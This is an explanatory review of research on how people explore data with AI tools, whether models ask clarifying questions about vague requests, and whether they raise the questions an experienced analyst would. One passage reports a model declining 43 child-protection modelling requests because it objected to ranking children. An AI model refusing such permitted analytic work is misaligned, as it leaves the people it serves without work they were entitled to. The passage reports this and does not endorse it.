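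Chat may reduce the compromise a little. *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), which examines how people look for datasets, cites earlier research in which people cut their requests down to keywords because they believed the system could handle nothing else. People write more when they can write freely, and three rambling sentences about promotions give an AI tool more information than an instruction to compare two groups.

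### Do people notice what they lack?

People ask for help when they sense that they are missing something, and people who know little about a subject may not sense it. In the best-known research on this, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that students in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, logic and grammar put themselves at about the 62nd percentile, when their scores put them at the 12th. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skill to do a task well and to recognise that they have done it badly.

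Critics answered that the pattern can arise even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability. If all the students, good and bad, guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overrate themselves by 53 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underrate themselves by 23. Luck adds to this effect because some people land in the bottom quarter after an unusually bad day but judge themselves by their normal performance. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared the intelligence scores and self-ratings of 929 people using methods meant to avoid these problems, and found no clear sign that low scorers had less insight into their ability than others.

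The critics are probably right about much of the original pattern. But their explanation also assumes that people judge their own performance only roughly, so the shop manager's feeling that she understands the result is weak evidence that she does.

### How people explore data with a language model

One way to find out what to ask about data is to explore it, which means looking through it without a fixed question. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), a study of 18 people who make data visualisations for a living, 17 used language models for exploration, more than used them for any other stage of the work. One said the model was taking care of the analysis. Others worried that it could constrain their creativity, and one would never use it to come up with ideas.

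In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), data workers were given the same dataset and goal, and their conversations with the AI averaged 29.5 turns. Their messages were about 24 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the replies were about 320. Tables and findings typically appeared within the first tenth of the conversation, or about three turns. Users therefore have a lot to read and react to from the start, and most of it depends on the first few questions they happened to ask.

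*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025), by Li, Appleby and colleagues, provides the best evidence on which questions people choose. They built LinkQ, which uses a language model to query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. Fourteen practitioners used it for tasks with a definite answer and for open-ended ones, such as reporting what recent Best Picture Oscar winners have in common.

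Thirteen of the 14 participants said they preferred LinkQ for open-ended tasks because they felt free to explore. But they rarely asked it the overall question, or what information about the films was available. They thought of a trait that winning films might share, such as genre, asked about it, and moved on to the next, so a trait that never occurred to them would not come up. Wrong answers could also stop them from asking more. LinkQ incorrectly found no vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, and one participant decided that this made sense because Chrome is so well supported.

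Li and colleagues suggest that people working with a language model may cover less of the data, perhaps because they ask only direct questions they expect it to handle. Users of older tools had good reason to do this. In *Conversational AI Threads for Visualizing Multidimensional Datasets* (2023), one participant asked a chatbot which factors improved a passenger's chances of surviving the *Titanic*, got an almost empty chart, and concluded that questions had to be careful and specific. Current models would handle that question easily, but people may still limit themselves to careful, specific questions out of habit.

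Nobody seems to have directly tested the suggestion about coverage. Li and colleagues had no group working without a language model, and their participants might have gone through the films trait by trait in a spreadsheet too. All 14 also had experience with both knowledge graphs and language models, so the study did not cover non-experts. *InsightLens* (2024) counted how many columns and topics its 12 participants explored, but it compared two ways of working with a language model. Making the same count for people with and without a language model would be simple enough, and would largely settle the question. The study should include people with no training, who may gain the most from a tool that can list what is in the file.

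A language model could also widen the search by suggesting questions itself. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly comes from outside data analysis. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025), 280 people restated a problem in new ways. The framings from people who had a model's help throughout were no more novel or useful than those from people who worked alone. Of the 218 people in the assisted group, 93 had trouble building on the model's ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. The study used early models, and current ones may do better.

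*Touching or Chatting* (2026) is more encouraging. Blind and low-vision people learned to read unfamiliar types of chart with tactile versions and an AI assistant. They valued the assistant because it could clear up points the prepared materials did not cover. It sometimes ended a reply by offering to explain more, such as the median, the spread or how to compare groups, and participants accepted such offers. Choosing from a list is easier than inventing a question, as van der Meij also found with schoolchildren, but it helps only if the right question is on the list. The shop manager's list would have to include a question about how the marketing team chose its recipients.

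## Whether AI tools ask for information the user left out

Suppose the clinic manager asks an AI tool how many regular patients the clinic lost this year. She hasn't said how many visits make someone a regular, how long a patient has to stay away to count as lost, or whether "this year" means since January or the past twelve months. The tool can't work these out from the appointment file, because they depend on what she means. Her request is underspecified, meaning it leaves open something the answer depends on.

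The tool can respond in three ways, which Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, call ask, assume and unaware:

- **Ask:** the tool asks how many months without a visit should count as lost, and waits for the reply.
- **Assume:** the tool gives a number and mentions that it counted patients as lost after six months without a visit.
- **Unaware:** the tool reports that the clinic lost 212 regular patients, with no sign that the request could mean anything else.

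A clarifying question asks the user what their request means. A stated assumption can partly serve the same purpose, but only if the manager reads it and recognises that six months is wrong for her clinic. "Unaware" describes what researchers can observe in the tool's reasoning and reply. The tool may have considered several readings without mentioning them, but that would not help the manager.

### Which gaps need a question

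No request states every detail, and a tool that asked about every missing one would be unusable. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) argues that people often leave details out on purpose because they expect the other party to fill them in. Someone who asks about the highest mountain means the highest in the world. Someone who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen leaves the choice of years to the system, and any sensible choice gives a useful answer. But if the question is only "What is the average temperature?", the system has no reasonable way to pick a place, so it should ask.

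Gomm and colleagues examined 15 sets of test questions about tables and found that few of the questions had only one possible reading. Such questions were especially rare in the sets that involved complex analysis, so missing information is normal in this kind of work. The researchers recommend that systems fill in what they reasonably can and disclose how they did it.

This account fits experienced users better than non-experts. An analyst who asks about the relationship between two columns may be happy to let the tool choose the statistic. The clinic manager didn't notice that "lost patient" needed a definition, so she never decided to leave it to the tool.

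### How researchers test this

The usual method is to take a complete task, remove a detail, and see what the model does without it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, describe the steps most fully:

1. They start with tasks that current models can do, or mostly do, when the instructions are complete.
2. A language model splits each set of instructions into pieces and scores each piece from 0 to 1 on how much the task depends on it (criticality) and how easily a model could infer it (guessability). The best pieces to remove have a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability).
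3. They delete one or two pieces. For example, an instruction might end up asking for the "top customers" without defining "top".
4. Several attempts at the shortened task show whether the gap matters. If the models always fail, it does. If they always succeed, they can fill it themselves.
5. They then let the models put questions to a simulated user, a second language model that has the original instructions. It answers questions about the missing pieces and otherwise tells the model to use its best judgement.

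The researchers count how often each model asks, what it asks about, and how much of the lost performance it recovers. Step 4 also catches deletions that create a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", and no reasonable assistant would ask for more information.

### Tests on data analysis

The simulated user needs to know the right answer to any question a tool might ask, which is difficult because published analyses seldom list every choice behind a figure. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recovers missing choices from the published results. In its running example, an article reports that the ratings of low-budget horror films have almost no relation to their budgets, but it doesn't define "low-budget". A language model rewrote its analysis code until the code reproduced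 the published correlation, which revealed a cut-off of $1 million. The simulated user could then give a tool the cut-off, but only if the tool asked for it.

The researchers built 1,420 problems this way from 338 articles and published the results in October 2025. They used another language model to check whether each conversation contained a clarifying question.

| Model | Conversations with a clarifying question | Correct answers |
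|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 71% |
| GPT-5-chat | 7% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 48% |

*Selected models, all running in the same simple program, from Dutta and colleagues.*

The models that asked the most questions had the lowest accuracy. This doesn't show that asking does harm, because those models were also weaker in other respects, and Dutta and colleagues never tested the same model without letting it ask. A likelier explanation is that o3 could guess most of the missing choices. It did much worse, with 54% correct, on the 103 problems whose code had been hardest to reconstruct. Guessing may be less reliable when an analysis involves many choices, though those problems may simply have been harder.

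How often a model asked also depended heavily on the software around it. GPT-4.1 asked in 8% of conversations in the simple program and in 57% through OpenAI's Assistants API, a ready-made service for running code. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 69% to 11% when it ran in a different program. So a person who uses the same model in two products may find that one asks questions far more often than the other.

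Two studies from October 2026 tested models on turning plain-language requests into database queries. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used 171 tasks with an average of 3.6 known gaps each. Claude Opus 4.8 asked about 2.6 of them. Its share of correct answers rose from 23% to 74% when it could both question the simulated user and explore the database, so asking accounts for only part of the improvement. *Beyond Correctness* also kept only tasks that the model could solve once it had all the missing details, so the model's scores would be lower on an ordinary mix of tasks.

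Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, isolated the effect of asking more cleanly. One model (Qwen3-8B, a small one) asked the questions and a second model wrote the query. On their main set of tasks, which included requests such as "list the top earners", the second model succeeded 26% of the time if nobody asked anything. It succeeded 67% of the time with the first model's questions and 86% with every gap filled. The questions therefore recovered about two-thirds of what the missing details had cost:

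(67 − 26) / (86 − 26) ≈ 0.68

On another of the six datasets, supplying the missing information made almost no difference, because the queries were so complex that the second model usually failed even when given a full description of what the user wanted.

### Tests on other kinds of work

Most research on clarifying questions concerns agents that do office work, repair code or search the web. The results may not carry over exactly to spreadsheets, but they cover more recent models than the Dutta study and show how widely models differ. Pu and colleagues published these ask rates in February 2026:

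| Model | Tasks with online tools | Office tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

*Share of attempts at underspecified tasks in which the model asked the simulated user at least one question, from Pu and colleagues.*

Asking helped most on the tasks with online tools. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of them without asking and 78% with asking, GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 44% to 65%. With complete instructions, the same models completed 93% to 100%. On office tasks, asking added only 4 to 7 points. All these figures count a task as completed if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. That overstates how well the models would do in practice, since a user would usually make one attempt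 and wouldn't know which of three results to believe.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested three of these models on some of the same office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models rank in the same order as they did overall in the earlier study, but all three rates are far lower. How often a model asks therefore depends partly on the set-up, so a buyer can't assume the rate will be the same in a different one.

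The study tested when an answer is still useful by supplying the missing detail at set points in the work, whether or not the model had asked. On the tasks with online tools, a missing detail about the goal helped most at the very start. Models succeeded on 78% of tasks if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% if they learned it at three-tenths, and 39% at seven-tenths, which was no better than never learning it (40%). Details about which data to use stayed useful for longer, and on code repair, even very late answers were better than none. Each figure is based on a small number of tasks, but the result for goals makes sense, because a model that has misunderstood the goal spends its early steps building the wrong thing. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through. Asking late probably matters less for a short spreadsheet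 analysis, which the tool can redo in a minute.

Huang, Li and colleagues (*AM-Bench*, October 2026) also found that the software running an AI agent affects how often it asks questions. They ran five models in each of four agent programs on 48 tasks. In three of the programs, agents asked a question in about 9% to 11% of underspecified runs on average. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 27%. Rates varied about twice as much between programs as between models.

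Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by assuming that an agent that asked would then have done as well as it did with complete instructions. The success rate was 76.5% with complete instructions and 12.5% when the goal was missing. Answers would have raised the lower rate to an estimated 36.6%, with most of the loss remaining because most agents hadn't asked.

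### The gaps that models miss

When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a rule against opening certain files, agents in the same test broke it in nearly every run. They still finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions. Even when agents got answers to their questions, their estimated success rate was 3%. This is a harsh test, since a human assistant would also break a rule that nobody mentioned. But users can easily miss this kind of gap, because it doesn't stop the agent from finishing the task.

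Wen and colleagues found something similar with deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers reworded requests after an unsatisfactory report. The three most often added a restriction (such as a period, place or group of people), a technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed these kinds of detail from almost 900 complete requests. When they removed all three kinds, GPT-5.4 asked a question 13% to 18% of the time, depending on the set of requests, and two smaller research models asked at most 2% of the time. When they removed only the restriction, GPT-5.4 asked less than 2% of the time.

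A request that leaves out a restriction usually still reads as a complete question. One full request asked about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the mention of tonsillectomy was removed, one of the smaller models wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood. Its report met 42% of the grading criteria for the original question, down from 83% with the full request. Across the study, removing details didn't make the citations significantly less accurate. A user could have checked every reference in the report, found them sound, and still not had an answer about tonsillectomies.

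The clinic manager's requests are likely to have gaps like this. If she asks for the missed-appointment rate but means the rate for first appointments only, her request is clear and complete but describes the wrong number.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help in this study either. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that gave no sign that information was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models detected only the more serious gaps, which were also the hardest to fill by guessing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. It also measured only the first answer, and much of the value of stating an assumption is that the user can then correct it.

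### Needless and unanswerable questions

A tool can also ask too many questions. Li and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to ask a fixed number of questions before writing a database query. Its accuracy rose from 65% with two questions to 89% with ten, but nearly half of the ten were wasted. On average, 2.9 questions per task were about things that didn't matter, and the simulated user had no answer to another 1.8. Most of the important gaps had come up in the early questions.

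The small model in the Ghoroghchian study was less efficient, with only 28% of its questions across the six datasets uncovering a new gap. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the attempts in which an agent asked something, and it found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts, 15% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Many questions also combined several into one. The worst case in the Dutta study was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, which sometimes kept asking for clarification or saying that data were missing, whatever the simulated user replied.

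Pu and colleagues write that a question interrupts the user and delays the work, and that too many questions wear down trust. To test whether a model takes these drawbacks into account, they added a sentence or two about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. In 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the user was waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed. Average progress on a task was 65% with the attentive user and 56% with the executive, compared with 39% when the model couldn't ask. A non-expert could try telling the tool that she is available and would rather answer questions than have it guess.

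### When a question is worth asking

The theory of the value of information, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966, gives a rule for this. A question is worth asking when the improvement it is expected to make to the result exceeds its cost:

value of a question = expected result with the answer − expected result without it

Suppose the manager asks which therapist has the highest rate of missed appointments, so that she can reorganise that person's schedule. The tool estimates a 70% chance that "missed" means only patients who never turned up, and a 30% chance that it includes late cancellations. The two definitions give different therapists. If the tool picks the wrong one, she wastes an hour on the wrong schedule, whereas answering a question about what she meant takes her one minute.

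- **If the tool guesses**, it picks the likelier reading. The expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes.
- **If the tool asks**, and she knows the answer, the loss is the one minute she spends answering.

Asking the question saves 17 minutes on average, so the tool should ask. Suppose the user also didn't say whether she wants a blue chart or a green one. With nothing to indicate her preference, the tool has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, but she could change the colour in half a minute. The expected loss from guessing is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes her to answer a question, so the tool should pick a colour without asking.

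Researchers often measure information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty, because it is easier to calculate than the effect on a decision. For a choice between two readings with probabilities p and 1 − p, the expected gain in bits is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.88 bits for the question about cancellations and 1 bit for the one about colour, so a tool that asked the most informative question would ask about colour. Choosing questions by information gain works well only if the remaining uncertainties all matter about equally, or if the tool also weighs what is at stake.

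In data analysis, the tool can often easily check whether a question matters. Here, it could calculate the rates under both interpretations of the manager's request. If the same therapist ranked first each time, the manager's answer couldn't change her decision, so there would be no need to ask, even if her meaning was unclear.

The rule depends on probabilities that the tool has to estimate. If it wrongly estimates a 99% chance that "missed" excludes cancellations, it calculates an expected loss from guessing of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 minutes and doesn't ask, which is the right decision given that estimate. Roughly the same thing happens when a tool fails to detect a gap, and a better rule for weighing losses wouldn't fix it. Pu and colleagues measured the benefit and the number of questions separately, and left combining them into one calculation for later work.

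### Why models tend to answer at once

Training is probably part of the explanation. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer usually trains it further on ratings of its replies. In the simplest version, a rater sees one request and two replies, and picks the better reply. If one reply is that the clinic lost 212 patients and the other is a question about what "lost" means, the first looks more helpful. The rater usually isn't the person who needed the number and never sees what would have happened next, so the rating doesn't reflect the benefit of the question.

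Dutta and colleagues also blame training that favours direct answers, but they didn't test this. Benchmarks built on complete questions also discourage models from asking, because a model gets no credit for replying with a question. Wen and colleagues point out that developers typically train research agents on complete requests too.

Even when a model recognizes a gap, it may not ask about it. Li and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to list its questions before asking any. It listed an average of 4.1 questions and asked 3.3. After a few answers or a look at the database, it often became confident enough to write the query and dropped the remaining questions without deciding that they were irrelevant. The researchers then kept the list in a separate program, which wouldn't accept a final query until the model had asked or deliberately removed every question. The share of known gaps that it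 asked about rose from 81% to 87.5%, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer with a gap still open fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. These gains are modest, but a company that builds a data tool could get them without retraining the model.

### Training models to ask

One way to train a model to ask clarifying questions is to reward it for how the whole conversation turns out. CollabLLM, a 2025 method, simulates how a conversation might continue after each reply and rewards replies that lead to a good result later, so a clarifying question can receive a higher reward than a quick answer.

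Ghoroghchian and colleagues rewarded the questions themselves. Their reward combines precision (P), the share of questions that uncover a new gap, with recall (R), the share of gaps uncovered:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a request has three gaps. A model that asks four questions and uncovers two of the gaps has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.67, for a reward of 0.57. A model that asks ten questions and uncovers all three has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1, but its reward is only 0.46 because seven of its questions uncovered no gap. If a request has no gaps, the model gets the full reward if it asks no questions and zero otherwise.

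After this training, the small model uncovered 77% of gaps on average across the six datasets, up from 68%. The share of its questions that uncovered something new rose from 28% to 32%, and the share of correct results rose from 50% to 55%. That last share rose by 12 percentage points on tasks like those in training, but by no more than about 4 on the four datasets the model hadn't trained on. Rewarding the model only for a correct final result worked less well, perhaps because a good question goes unrewarded if the second model then writes a bad query. The researchers trained each version only once, so that comparison is tentative.

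The reward also gives every gap equal weight, unlike the calculation for the clinic manager. A question about the colour of a chart would receive the same reward as one about cancellations if both were on the list of gaps.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, models were to ask rather than guess when a request in a live conversation was significantly unclear. By default, they were not to ask when no one was there to reply. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should now serve what people value, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations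 their instructions don't cover, as happens when a request is underspecified.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want but didn't ask for. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone and keep working in the meantime, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse.

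Both companies' documents aim for much the same balance as the value-of-information rule, but they don't show how well the models achieve it. In the Li study, Claude Opus 4.8, which came out after the constitution, still failed to ask about roughly one in four of the known gaps.

### Simulated users know the answer

None of these studies had real non-experts answer the questions. The simulated users had the missing details and gave them to any model that asked, so the gains measure how much asking can help when users know exactly what they want. In the Dutta study, one model asked whether to ignore missing values or impute them (fill them in with estimates), and the simulated user looked up the answer in the code. The clinic manager might not know what imputing is and might pick an option just to move on.

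This lowers the value of a question. If she had only a 50% chance of knowing whether "missed" includes late cancellations, asking would prevent about 9 minutes of expected loss instead of 18. The question would still be worth a minute of her time, but many less important questions would not. A confident wrong answer would be worse than no answer, because the tool would then treat it as correct.

Simulated users can also be too generous in crediting a model with finding missing information. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested this by showing the questioning model a different request from the simulated user's, so its questions should mostly have missed the gaps in the user's request. On one dataset, a simulated user built on Gemma 3 still credited the model with uncovering 71% of the gaps, compared with 10% for one built on Qwen3-14B. With the original requests, 69% of results on that dataset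 were correct with the Gemma user and 58% with the Qwen user, although the questioning model was the same. Some of the gains in this field may therefore come from lenient simulated users.

How a tool words its question probably matters more with real people. If the tool asks the manager how to treat missing values in the attendance column, she may have no opinion. But if it asks whether a blank means the patient didn't come or the receptionist forgot to fill it in, she can answer at once. Benchmarks that score a question by whether it matches a missing detail would give both questions the same credit.

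## Whether AI tools raise the questions an experienced analyst would raise

An AI tool that is good at spotting vague requests may still not ask where the data came from, what decision depends on the answer, or what the answer should be compared with. An experienced analyst would ask these questions, but the user's wording doesn't prompt them. Suppose a user asks, "Did the discount email raise purchases?" The tool could settle every ambiguity in that request, including the dates and what counts as a purchase, and never ask how the marketing team chose who got the email.

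### What statisticians ask their clients

Statisticians have long complained that their profession neglects the client's question. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, wrote that too much statistical work takes a superficial view of that question and adopts a technique because it has a solid history or the software is available. He thought that turning a client's problem into a statistical question was one of the hardest parts of an analysis.

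Some consulting services now publish the questions they ask. SC-CTSI's *What to Ask During A Consultation*, by biostatisticians at a medical research institute in Southern California, lists about 30. They cover how the researchers found their participants, whom they excluded, whether there was a control group, and whether anything else could have affected the results. Another is whether the spreadsheet uses colour to record anything important, which a program reading the cells could easily miss. The consulting service at Northwestern University asks whether the intervention was independent of other factors, and whether there was anything particular about how the client collected the data. Kirk (1991) suggests adding an open question, "Are there any other things I should know about?"

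A client's passing remark can matter as much as the list. In one of Kimball's cases, a geneticist was comparing mutations caused by neutrons with mutations caused by gamma rays. He mentioned that he had "corrected" the neutron doses because about 7% of that radiation was gamma rays. He had cut the doses by 7%, but his mutation counts still included those caused by the gamma rays. The statistician could have found this out by asking what the correction was.

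Six questions cover most of this ground, and some of them would have exposed the fault in the discount email analysis:

| Question | Answer in the discount email example |
|---|---|
| What decision depends on this? | Whether to send more emails. The manager therefore needs to know what the email caused, which is a strong hint. |
| How were the data collected? | The team emailed mostly regular customers. This exposes the fault. |
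| Who is missing? | Nobody, as far as the example goes. |
| What does one row stand for? | One customer, so there is no problem here. |
| Compared with what? | With customers who mostly buy only occasionally. This exposes the fault. |
| What would change your mind? | Perhaps learning that regular customers would have bought anyway. |

The questions that don't help here would reveal other faults. Asking what one row stands for would show that the clinic's 6,000 appointments came from only 900 patients, and asking who is missing would uncover the 700 appointments with no attendance recorded.

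The question about the decision matters because the same data can need different analyses for different decisions. In *Probability as a Basis for Action* (1975), Deming assumed that people carry out every statistical study in order to act, and he distinguished two kinds. An enumerative study supports action on the things studied, such as sending a voucher to everyone in the file who bought something. An analytic study supports action on future cases, such as next month's customers. A larger sample can make the sampling error in an enumerative study as small as you like, but Deming argued that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic one. The shop manager's decision is analytic, and her z-score of 10 only rules out chance as the explanation for a gap among past customers.

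Which average to use depends on the question. When American baseball players went on strike in 1994, they and the club owners disagreed about the average salary. According to Significance's *Deluded data science*, the players could use the median and the owners the mean because they were asking different questions. The mean multiplied by the number of players gives the total wage bill, while the median shows what a player in the middle earns.

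The SC-CTSI list doesn't include "What would change your mind?" It does include a question about a power analysis, which works out how large a study needs to be and requires the client to say how small an effect would still matter. Asking what would change the manager's mind can also save work, because if she would send more emails whatever the result, she doesn't need the analysis.

Hand returned to the subject in 2026, using Simpson's paradox, the reversal in the email example. The overall comparison and the comparison within groups answer different questions, and a person who sees both can decide which one fits the real problem. Hand then asked what happens when people see only one, as the shop manager did.

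### Writing questions on request

An AI tool might write good questions on request, raise them unprompted during a task, or pick the one that matters most. It could be good at one of these and poor at the others. In one small study, researchers compared models with a human at writing questions on request. Researchers have also tested whether models raise problems unprompted, but mostly with one problem at a time. Nobody seems to have measured whether tools pick the most important question.

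In a small study, *Data Therapist*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2025) built a tool that asks people questions about their own data so that an outsider, such as a chart designer, can understand it. When someone uploads a table, a language model writes 30 questions, then adds five more each time the person writes a note. The screen shows up to ten at once, and about half of them come from a standard list for documenting datasets. The model also checks whether each answer addresses the question and explains what is wrong if it doesn't.

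Eight experts took part, two each from accounting, molecular biology, political science and usable security (the study of how people use security measures). Each pair chose a dataset that both understood but outsiders would find difficult. One partner spent 45 minutes explaining it in writing with the tool. The other did the same with a human interviewer, who stepped in when the expert got stuck or stopped for more than 20 seconds. Later, the experts rated how informative their own notes and their partner's were.

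| Source of the note | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Human interviewer's prompting | 3.74 |
| Same experts, unaided | 3.47 |
| Model-written question | 3.11 |
| Question from the standard list | 2.22 |
| Same experts as the two rows above, unaided | 3.61 |

*Averages across the four fields, from Shin and colleagues.*

The interviewer drew out slightly better notes than the experts wrote on their own, and the model drew out worse ones. The gap between interviewer and model ranged from almost nothing in usable security (3.80 against 3.72) to more than a point in political science (3.82 against 2.75).

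The model was good at asking about the mechanism behind the data, such as how cash moved through a resort company's accounts. One accountant said it seemed to know something about accounting. The model was worse at judging what a lay person wouldn't understand. In molecular biology and political science, the human interviewer kept asking about variables whose meaning was still unclear. The model tended to skip these and ask what insights the data might offer, or about events in the wider world. It may have skipped them because it had already interpreted them, correctly or not.

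Each field had only one expert per method, so any of these gaps could reflect a difference between two people rather than between methods. Scores also rose with how specialised the knowledge was, from 1 for things a lay person would know to 5 for things only some specialists would know, so a plain fact that overturned an analysis might score low. The models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the experts were explaining their data rather than making a decision. Still, like the clinic manager, they knew things about their data that the file didn't contain.

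### Raising a problem unprompted

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, published in November 2026 by Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston of the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether models notice one problem when nobody mentions it. A child-protection agency wants to predict which children are at risk, to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. Its records show which children were reported again within six months. But the agency investigated some of the earlier cases and offered those families services, which may have lowered the children's risk.

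Suppose that in one group of children, 60% would be reported again if nobody stepped in, but only 10% after services. If the agency investigated 90% of these cases, the records would show:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

A second group with a 20% risk, which the agency never investigated, would appear to be in more danger. A model trained on these records could predict past outcomes accurately and still lead staff to ignore the children who most need help.

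One remedy is to train the model only on cases the agency did not investigate. In symbols, X is what the file records about a case, T is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if not, Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome if nobody had stepped in. The agency needs the expected value of Y(0), and under certain assumptions:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This holds if, among cases that look the same in the file, the decision to investigate was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. Every kind of case must also include some that were not investigated.

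Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic this task and similar ones about patients in a care programme and jobseekers in a training scheme. Each request described the columns, showed ten rows and asked for a program. The child-protection request even stated that investigated families had received services. Each request came in seven versions, with help ranging from none to full instructions. The researchers used a language model to score the 9,240 replies, after checking its scores against a human's.

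| Models and request | Child protection | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, plain-language hint | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, plain-language hint | 100% | 99% | 99% |

*Share of programs that estimated the right quantity, from Zhang and Coston. The newer models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.*

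The newer models did much better, but without a hint they were reliable only on the employment data. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 30 employment requests right but only 7 of the 30 on child protection. The employment data are famous in research on cause and effect, so Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that literature.

The newer models' replies often mentioned a problem that their programs did not fix. Without a hint, 80% of their child-protection replies mentioned the problem in the explanation, but only 23% of the programs dealt with it. Of the 86 replies that mentioned it without fixing it, 63 stated explicitly that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention. An analyst could act on that warning at once, but a hotline manager would first have to realise that it made the program unsuitable for her purpose.

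When the request said to train only on uninvestigated cases, nearly all the programs did so, but only 21% of the newer models' replies and 2% of the older models' replies named any assumption behind the method. An experienced analyst would want to know whether the families the agency hadn't investigated were comparable with those it had. GPT-5.6 Sol did raise a concern outside what the study was testing. It declined 43 of the child-protection requests because it objected to ranking individual children and families.

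No human analysts did these tasks, so nobody knows how many would have spotted the problem. People with real clients make similar mistakes. Schuler's *Statistical Consulting* lists "I want to predict who will benefit from a program" as a request that sounds like prediction but is about cause and effect. The models also received only one message, and the researchers scored the programs and explanations, not whether the models asked anything.

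### Finding insights and following an expert

Other benchmarks give a model more freedom to decide what to look for. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tables, each with a goal and ten reference findings that a language model helped write and people checked. AI agents wrote their own questions, typically three in each of four rounds, and answered them from the data. Two language models then scored the findings from 0 to 1 on recall and precision. Recall measures how closely the agent's findings matched each reference finding, and precision measures how closely each of the agent's findings matched any reference finding.

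The best combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in the program Agent Poirot, scored 0.55 for recall and 0.63 for precision. The same model without an agent program scored 0.33 and 0.35, so much of the ability came from software that made it keep generating questions. The researchers conclude from the higher precision that agents tend to report safe findings and explore too little. That may be true, but precision exceeded recall by an average of only 0.02 across all the set-ups. An agent could also lose points for a good finding that wasn't on the list.

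The benchmark supplies a goal with each table, so it leaves out the analyst's first conversation with the client. The researchers rewrote vague goals to specify what the agent should measure and compare. Ten human experts scored a sample of the results, but no human analysts did the task. The paper acknowledges that many useful insights depend on knowledge that isn't in a table.

*DataSage* (2025) reports that, in tests, Agent Poirot found a sharp drop in sales in northern China in early February and attributed it to random variation. An analyst who knew the region would probably have asked about Lunar New Year, which often falls around then.

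Agents can also misunderstand what each row represents, although the file usually contains that information. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a plan that averaged the books' average ratings when it should have averaged the ratings from all the individual reviews. If one book has 99 reviews averaging 4.5 stars and another has a single one-star review, the plan's method gives 2.75 stars, while the correct average is about 4.5.

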